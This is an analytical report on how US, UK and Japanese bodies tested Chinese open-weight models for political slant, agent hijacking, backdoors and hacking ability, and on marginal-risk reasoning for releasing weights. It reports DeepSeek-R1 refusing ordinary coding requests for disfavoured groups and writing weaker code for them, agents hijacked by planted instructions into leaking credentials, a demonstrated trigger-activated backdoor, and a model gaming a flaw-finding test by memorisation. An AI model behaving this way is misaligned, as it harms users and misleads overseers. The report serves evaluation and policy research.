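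These results do not cancel out CAISI's, because favouring a policy based on who endorses it is a different fault from repeating a false account of a historical event. But they show that CAISI measured how much Chinese government messaging each model repeats, which is narrower than measuring how biased the models are. A matching test would list misleading claims that American officials have made and count how often every model repeats them. CAISI has little reason to build one, because its mandate covers foreign influence only in adversaries' systems, but a university could. Until someone does, CAISI's results are a useful warning to buyers about Chinese models, but they are poor evidence that American models are neutral.

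Neither CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment nor its report on V4 Pro contains a political test. This removes one of Hartford's complaints, but it leaves companies without an official political test result for either model.

### The app, the hosted model and the local copy

Hartford's most technical charge is that NIST confused three ways of using DeepSeek. The differences affect some risks and not others:

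| | DeepSeek's app or API | Another company's server | The user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts | DeepSeek, in China | The hosting company | Nobody else |
| Who can add filters or change the model | DeepSeek | The hosting company | The user |
| Does the political slant in the weights remain? | Yes | Yes, unless the host changes it | Yes, unless the user changes it |
| Can a planted instruction hijack an agent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

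The concern about data belongs almost entirely to the first column. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* notes that, under the company's privacy policy, user data is stored in China and subject to Chinese law, which requires firms to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine does not face this problem, because the weights are a file of numbers that cannot connect to DeepSeek.

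Hartford's charge does not hold for the tests themselves. Ticong reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, not the company's service, so the results on hijacking, jailbreaks and political content apply to the local copies that Hartford recommends. He also complains that NIST counted downloads while warning about security, but the count is relevant because a weakness in the weights reaches everyone who downloads them.

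The charge is partly right about NIST's announcement. NIST does not claim there that DeepSeek's models send data to China, but it also does not explain which way of using the models it means. The announcement switches between DeepSeek's "models" and "products" and quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's warning about "relying on foreign AI". A reader could easily take the line about agents that "exfiltrated user login credentials" to mean that the model spies on its users, when those agents were following a simulated attacker's instructions. NIST could have prevented much of the confusion with one sentence stating that CAISI had tested downloaded weights and had not examined the app.

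Other official documents fit Hartford's description better. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in a single sentence that the app "siphons data" to China and that the model behind it covertly censors information. The report treats both as properties of "DeepSeek", although the first claim is about a service and the second is about a set of weights.

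In its later GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI states more clearly which copy of the model it tested and warns that hosted copies might give different results.

The warning is justified, because a hosted copy can behave differently from the original. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the comparison models, most of them Western, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not. The study does not establish what caused the difference. A company that rents a model should therefore test the copy it will use, since neither CAISI's result nor DeepSeek's reputation necessarily applies to that copy.

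### What a local copy can still contain

Watching the network traffic, as Hartford recommends, is a good way to show that a chat with a local model stays private. It is of little use for an agent, because agents send emails and fetch web pages as part of their job, and it cannot detect bad advice or faulty code.

The best evidence of such a problem in a released model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, tested the original DeepSeek-R1 weights without the app's filters. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied whom the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the programming. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variants, for 30,250 answers in all.

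R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time when the instructions contained no politically sensitive detail, and 27.2% of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In a separate experiment, R1 built a Uyghur community group's website that looked finished but let anyone open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

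The 27.2% figure has a margin of error of more than five percentage points either way, because each variant produced only 250 answers. The most striking result among 121 variants will also tend to overstate the effect. Another AI model graded the code, and its grades matched a human checker's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. The general pattern across several sensitive groups is more convincing than the size of the Tibet result.

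CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line also led it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. If so, the flaws are a side effect of censorship. That weakens Hartford's claim that political slant is purely a matter of opinion, since here it may have made software less secure.

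R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so no outside filter could have caused this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also suggests an internal cause. It identified a feature linked to Chinese government positions inside both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and tested the feature's effect by strengthening and weakening it while the models answered 30 neutral questions.

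Users can change the weights, but removing refusals may not remove the slant. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese originals, and found official Chinese messaging in the models of all ten. The researchers also note that versions of DeepSeek with the refusals removed still gave guided answers, because Chinese information policy covers what to tell people as well as what to withhold.

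The AI company CTGT had more success with distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Albergotti reports that CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model did not inherit the censorship when CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. CTGT tried only one pairing of models. It also designed the new model for financial reasoning, so that model may have seen few political answers during training. The result shows that a company can build on a Chinese model without inheriting its politics, though the company would still have to check its new model for censorship.

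A deliberate backdoor would be more serious than any of this. It is a behaviour trained into a model that stays dormant until a particular word, date or situation appears. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates one in a model built for the purpose, which works normally as a local agent until a set condition triggers it to leak the user's credentials. But Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that nobody had produced solid evidence of a security backdoor in a Chinese model, and Hartford is right that NIST reported none in DeepSeek's weights.

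Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss a well-made backdoor, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has warned, and specialised tools offer only partial reassurance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found that an auditor can often read part of the trigger from the weights without running the model, but that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

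These limits apply to any developer's model, American or Chinese. Anyone can at least run such a scan on DeepSeek's weights, but outsiders cannot run one on GPT-5.5 unless OpenAI gives them access. CrowdStrike's experiment needs no special access, only ordinary programming tasks with the customer's name changed. CAISI could run it on both American and Chinese models, and add names that might be sensitive in the United States.

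## Hacking tests and their limits

The government hacking tests measure how well a model can attack other people's computers when it doesn't refuse. In July 2026 the best open-weight models were well behind the leading closed ones on these tests. By December Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, on UK AISI's newest simulated networks. Software can check whether an attack worked, so these results depend less on a grader's judgement than refusal scores do. They still depend heavily on how the testers set up each model and which defences they leave out.

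### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A narrow task tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. UK AISI used 70 of these tasks for its July comparison and sorted them by the experience a person would need. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 call for three to ten years, and 8 call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, and AISI reported the average success rate.

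Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests how well models can build attacks from known flaws in V8, the engine Chrome uses to run web code. In each of its 41 tasks, the model receives the flawed version and the patch that later fixed it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Each task is worth up to 16 points. Crashing the program earns some of them, and arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses, earns all 16. The percentage score averages this partial credit, so a model can score 32% without completing a single attack.

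A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range AISI has used most, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a path of 32 steps from the first foothold to the final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI counts the steps it completes. A model needs hacking skill to get far, but it also has to plan and recover from mistakes over a long job. When a model stalls, the step count doesn't show which of these abilities it lacks.

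### UK AISI's estimate of the gap

AISI concluded in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

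One of AISI's results falls outside the published estimate of 4 to 7 months. V4 Pro got less far on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on this kind of test. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but it fits V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks.

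AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. But only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, where differences between strong models matter most. The figure for 2025 comes from internal tests that AISI summarises without describing in detail, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap narrowed.

Using Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a later model, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Two groups using different methods have therefore estimated a lag of roughly half a year, so AISI's figure is unlikely to be much too high or too low.

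### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 found a larger difference. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, it achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20, a difference far too large to be luck. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier.

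But Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in 1 of its 10 attempts. The first model to do so was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts, followed by GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview in April, so the first full success by an open-weight model came about three months after the first by a closed one. By then, closed models were succeeding more often. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and by July the best closed model had reached 7 of 10.

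As in CAISI's other capability tests, the American models ran without their filters. This made the test a fair comparison of ability, and it did not make the American models look safer. But the test is a poor guide to what the public could get from each model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that ordinary users could hardly reach the hacking abilities the test revealed in the American models. Anyone could soon download Kimi K3, however, and use the abilities it had shown. For someone without special access, the difference between 17 steps and 28.5 therefore overstates the advantage of using a closed model.

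The Decoder also suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain why Kimi K3 was weak at building attacks. If Moonshot AI trained it partly on Claude's answers, the filters would have kept most advanced hacking out of that material. This is speculation about how one company trained its model, and another Chinese developer soon made rapid progress on the same benchmark with GLM-5.3.

The test set-up may have limited Kimi K3's performance. The testers stopped every cyber-range attempt at the token limit, which penalises a model that writes at length before it acts. An attacker with the weights and enough money could let the model continue past that limit.

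### GLM-5.3 and its many scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after that assessment and published the weights about two weeks later. It built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. On the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. Baptista and Chen report that when the models had to turn flaws into working attacks under a time limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

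CAISI's September assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the British one, tested the model too. Its results appear in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which also gives CAISI's score as about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. The published ExploitBench scores are:

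| Tester and date | How it counted attempts | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 July | Not stated | 21.4% | – | – | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | Not stated | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| Z.ai, August | Three, results pooled | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 40.0% |
| CAISI, September | Best of three | – | – | About 61% | – |
| Japan's institute, October | One | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | 32.6% |

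All three testers of GLM-5.3, including its developer, Z.ai, scored it above 50%. This is strong evidence that CAISI did not invent or greatly inflate the model's ability. CAISI's score is seven points higher than Z.ai's, but the two used different software around the model, which could account for the difference.

The Japanese institute nearly reported that GLM-5.3 performed much worse than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In the first test, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 17.5%. The institute then found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings at once so that the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, kept new reasoning in the task record, and explicitly requested reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1% and GLM-5.2's to 21.0%. The institute could not determine which change had mattered most.

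This is the clearest evidence that a careless set-up can hide an open-weight model's ability. An evaluator who stopped after the first test would have told network defenders that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 had probably avoided the same mistake by following Z.ai's advice to preserve the model's reasoning. The table is still slightly unfair to one closed model, Opus 4.8, because the Japanese institute did not retest it with the new settings. However, GLM-5.3 is ahead even if we use CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8.

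### Why GLM-5.2 scored both 21.4% and 24%

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment six days later. Neither publication explains the difference. The most likely reason is that CAISI ran each task three times and changed how it combined the results. The lower figure would be the average of the three attempts, and the higher one would count everything the model achieved in any of them.

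Z.ai describes this second method on its download page. The scores it lists there for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 round to the two figures in the joint assessment. The Japanese institute made only one attempt per task and got 21.0%, close to CAISI's lower figure. By September, CAISI was using the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3.

The margins of error in CAISI's July assessment support the same explanation. There are 41 tasks with 16 points each, or 656 points, and three attempts at each task make 1,968. If every point were an independent success or failure, the standard error of a score p would be

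√(p(1 − p) / 1968).

With three attempts per task, the formula gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.2's 21.4%, which matches the margin CAISI published. It also reproduces the 1.1 points CAISI published for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It would not reproduce these margins with two or four attempts, so CAISI very probably averaged three attempts per task to get the 21.4%.

The match also suggests that CAISI's margins are too narrow. Points within a task are not independent, because a model that can run its own code has normally earned the points for the easier stages too. A few tasks can therefore move the score more than a margin of 0.9 implies.

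The difference of 2.6 points does not change any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but the method matters more for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored 52.1% in a single attempt, slightly below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, apparently as an average. Someone who instead compared Mythos Preview's 57.2% with GLM-5.3's 61% in September would wrongly conclude that an open-weight model had overtaken Mythos Preview. CAISI would prevent this error by stating in each report the number of attempts and how it combined them.

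### What a high exploit score leaves open

ExploitBench overstates the danger in one respect, because it tests V8 alone. A real browser surrounds the engine with further protections, including a sandbox that confines the web page's code, so an attack that takes control of V8 in the test would not necessarily get out of the browser, let alone take over the computer. The top result, arbitrary code execution, is also rarer than readers might infer from the average score. GLM-5.3 achieved it in 7 of 41 tasks in the Japanese test.

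The flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them, or even complete attacks. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its attacks or reproduced them from its training data. A model that can only reproduce known attacks may not be able to exploit a flaw that nobody has described, but those attacks would work just as well against an organisation that has not installed last year's security updates.

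Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found direct evidence of memorisation in a different test, in which it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws it had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. It can't do this with a flaw that was in the program from the start, so this kind of test exaggerates how well the model would find real flaws. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem may inflate scores for both open and closed models without favouring either.

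Memory is unlikely to fully explain GLM-5.3's results. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. These attacks required it to choose its own route and recover from failures. Z.ai has also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). If the model found a good share of these flaws and they were new, it can do more than repeat what it has read. However, the evidence about these flaws comes from Z.ai itself.

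A model with a low hacking score may still improve with further training. Extra hacking training made little difference when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. But with GLM-5.3, Z.ai later more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without changing the base model. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computers, though a well-funded group could raise a published model's score by training it further.

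### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks in December 2026. On a small company network called "Doing Life", Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42 and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it.

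Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two successes with a rate of about 3% to 56%. If both models had a 25% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would differ in about four out of five comparisons like this. AISI would need roughly 300 attempts with each model to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 20%.

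AISI describes Kimi's performance as comparable rather than better, which fits this evidence. But ten attempts are too few to establish that the models are equal, and one model could be considerably better than the other. Average step counts would narrow the uncertainty because they also use information from failed attempts.

Even a tie is a large change from July, when Kimi K3 was significantly below the leading American models. The size of the change is hard to state because the ranges are different and have no common scale. Open-weight models still had not caught up with the best closed ones, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had drawn level with Mythos 5, which was no longer a leading closed model. Neither could break into "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so a week earlier.

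### Networks without defenders

None of AISI's ranges has staff watching for intruders. "The Last Ones" also has no defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. The model also starts inside the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in. These conditions make success easier than it would be against a company with a competent security team. AISI warned in December that "neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

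The lack of defenders inflates the scores of open and closed models alike, so it does not obviously make the comparison unfair. It could still distort the comparison if one model works quietly and another sets off every alarm, because both would get the same score on the range. A range that recorded alarms and ended the attempt after a certain number would show the difference without a human defender.

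The range is more realistic for the many organisations that lack a competent security team. UK AISI and CAISI limited their July finding to such targets, writing that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't establish how often the model would succeed.

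A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker, who can try many times. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. With a 30% chance per attempt, that rises to about 97%. Repeated attempts on the same company might alert it, but a criminal who wants money can spread them over ten companies. The range also requires the model to work alone. A person with some experience could help it past the step where it stalls, and AISI's average step counts do not show how much further the two would get together.

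Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an argument from sceptics of the tests: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that a high score leads directly to disaster. But OpenAI put filters around the public version of GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can run without filters.

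## How much danger a release of weights adds

UK AISI's December tests showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a small simulated network by itself. The tests could not measure how many more real companies criminals will break into because Moonshot AI published the weights, since that number also depends on who uses the model, what those people could already do without it and how well their targets defend themselves.

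### From a test score to expected harm

Researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI have tried to carry the calculation all the way from test scores to damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable attackers. They estimated the yearly harm from each kind by multiplying four factors:

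expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each works 80% of the time once the previous one has worked. The whole attack then succeeds about 33% of the time. A model that makes one step certain, however high its score on that step, raises the total only to about 41%.

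Hacking tests mainly measure the chance of success. To link benchmark results to the other factors, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The experts considered attacks on small and medium-sized companies and estimated each factor assuming the attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success.

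The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. Given the same benchmark tasks, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One obstacle is that attackers publish little about their operations, and usually only about their successes. The study is therefore better evidence of how widely risk estimates can differ for the same benchmark results than of how much damage AI will cause.

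### The same score under different baselines

Some of the expected harm would happen even if the developer kept the weights private. Marginal risk is the difference the release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

To estimate how much danger a release of weights adds, an evaluator first needs to know who gains access. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. The framework is unusual because the safety group Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, an open-weight developer.

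The evaluator needs to know what attackers could already do with search engines, older hacking tools, closed models and earlier open-weight models. Defenders may also respond to the release by fixing flaws, and may use the new model to do it.

A hypothetical example shows how much these facts matter. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack ten small companies a year, and each successful attack does $100,000 of damage. With older tools, 1% of attacks succeed. A new open-weight model completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and it raises the success rate against real companies to 5%.

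| Situation (invented) | Successful attacks a year without the release | With the release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have only older tools | 20 | 100 | $8 million |
| An equally good closed model exists, but only 20 groups get past its filters | 28 | 100 | $7.2 million |
| An equally good open-weight model is already available | 100 | 100 | None |
| Attackers have only older tools, and defenders use the new model to hold the success rate to 2% | 20 | 40 | $2 million |
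| Attackers have only older tools, and the release attracts 200 more groups | 20 | 200 | $18 million |

The model has the same test score in every row. The second and third rows matter most to the dispute over fairness, because they show that the marginal risk may hardly change if an equally capable closed model exists, but can fall to zero if an equally capable open-weight model does.

The table gives the added harm in dollars because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks.

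### What researchers and the US government concluded in 2024

Early studies of open models often contradicted one another because each covered a different part of this calculation. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for a complete analysis. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven studies they examined were incomplete by this standard. They, including some who worked at Meta and Hugging Face, added that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong.

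"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the marginal risk of open models for two threats and reached different conclusions. It judged the risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and no developer could enforce a filter.

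In giving a low estimate for hacking, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions matter more now than they did then. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has foreseen, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

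The US government adopted much the same approach that July. After receiving 332 public comments on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technology and from open models already released. By that standard, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

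NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and keep the option of restricting them. Officials were to choose indicators of danger, set a threshold for each, and consider acting when an indicator crossed its threshold. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released a dangerous model.

Since then, the evidence on hacking has changed more than the policy has. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users automating the search for software flaws with an open model. By the end of 2026 an open-weight model could carry out a whole attack on an undefended network. NTIA's finding that the evidence was insufficient barely applies to models like that.

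CAISI and UK AISI now do much of the monitoring that NTIA proposed, and the White House's voluntary review framework does not restrict open models, as NTIA advised. But Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing tiers of openness on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Without agreed thresholds, a developer cannot know in advance which test results would count against a release, and a government can call almost any result alarming or acceptable.

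### Whether comparable models are already available

The best argument for open-weight developers, shown in the third row of the table, is that releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning when the existing abilities are cheap and accessible. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related argument about American rules. Stoica argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious users elsewhere.

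The argument works well for the models in CAISI's first study. When the study came out in September 2025, gpt-oss was free to download, scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks and had refused none of OpenAI's hacking exercises, so an attacker who could not get DeepSeek V3.1 would have lost very little. The same seems to have been true in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1-0528 and an earlier Kimi model performed comparably on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Hartford's view that the public heard an exaggerated account of the danger is strongest for these models.

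It works less well for the models of late 2026. GLM-5.3 was far better at building attacks than the earlier open-weight models with published ExploitBench scores, and the only model known to match Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new networks is Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. AISI could measure how much danger Kimi K3.1 Pro added by running GLM-5.3 on the same networks. If GLM-5.3 did nearly as well, Moonshot AI would have a good defence.

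Releasing a model's weights can add danger even when an equally capable closed model exists, because the closed model may refuse to do the work that attackers want done. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Someone who wanted help with those tasks could therefore get it much more easily from GLM-5.2 than from Opus 4.7.

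Closed models still belong in the baseline, because their protections can fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. A fair estimate would count the attackers who get past those protections, but government tests do not measure how many do, whether they are run with the filters on or off.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Comparing each release with the previous one can make every release look acceptable while the total danger grows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring added danger. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers often don't make clear in their safety policies which baseline they use.

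Suppose yearly harm starts at $2 million and each of ten releases raises it by 20%. After the tenth, the total is about $12.4 million, more than six times the starting level. Each developer could truthfully report that its release raised harm by only 20%, but the tenth release alone adds about $2.1 million, more than the yearly total before any of the releases.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones. In their January 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues recommend setting a tolerable level of total risk before comparing models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies may count the risk they expect from competitors, each can excuse its own recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

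Developers can reasonably reply that the rising baseline does not make any single release more harmful than the marginal calculation shows. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private and another company had published an equal model a month later, Moonshot AI would have delayed the release of such a model by one month. It would also be unfair to blame the tenth developer for the harm added by the first nine.

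But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that when one company copies another's weaker protections, total risk stays level only under certain conditions. Accidents such as bad medical advice tend to increase with the number of users. One company that lowers its standards may also lead many others to do the same.

Evaluators should report both baselines because they measure different things. A post-AI baseline shows what stopping one release would achieve, while a pre-AI baseline shows whether society can tolerate the combined danger from all releases, which no single developer controls. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote says that small increases can compound. It advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically but gives no number at which they should stop.

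### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Even if websites such as Hugging Face delete a model, people who have a copy can keep sharing it.

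Harm can last longer when a model's weights are open. In the first row of the invented example, the new model adds $8 million of harm a year. If it were closed and the developer blocked the misuse after one month, the added harm would be about $0.7 million. With open weights, the harm would continue until defences improved or attackers moved on to something better. Wrongly judging a model to be safe therefore does much more harm when its weights are public.

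Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also want developers to judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after further training. Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, put its name to this, so at least one such developer agrees that open and closed models of equal ability should sometimes be treated differently. Open-source developers can still object to how governments measure the danger.

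The size of the newest models reduces the problem somewhat. According to NTIA, large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where hosting companies can respond to complaints. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor use. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes expertise and computing power. But others may soon be able to afford to run one too, since each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost only about $42.

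### Preparation time for defenders

AISI calls the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In 2024, NTIA had proposed measuring the same gap as a "policymaking runway", the time officials have to act before an ability appears in an open model.

A few months can make a large difference. Suppose a hospital needs five months to find its weak points, test repairs and install them. If open-weight models are seven months behind, the hospital finishes two months before they catch up, but if they are four months behind, it is exposed for a month. AISI's July estimate of the lag was four to seven months, so the hospital could not tell which case to expect.

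The interval also helps some defenders more than others. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI. A small company outside that initiative benefits only if its software suppliers fix the flaws and it installs the updates. AISI measured how long defenders have, but nobody has shown how much of that time they use.

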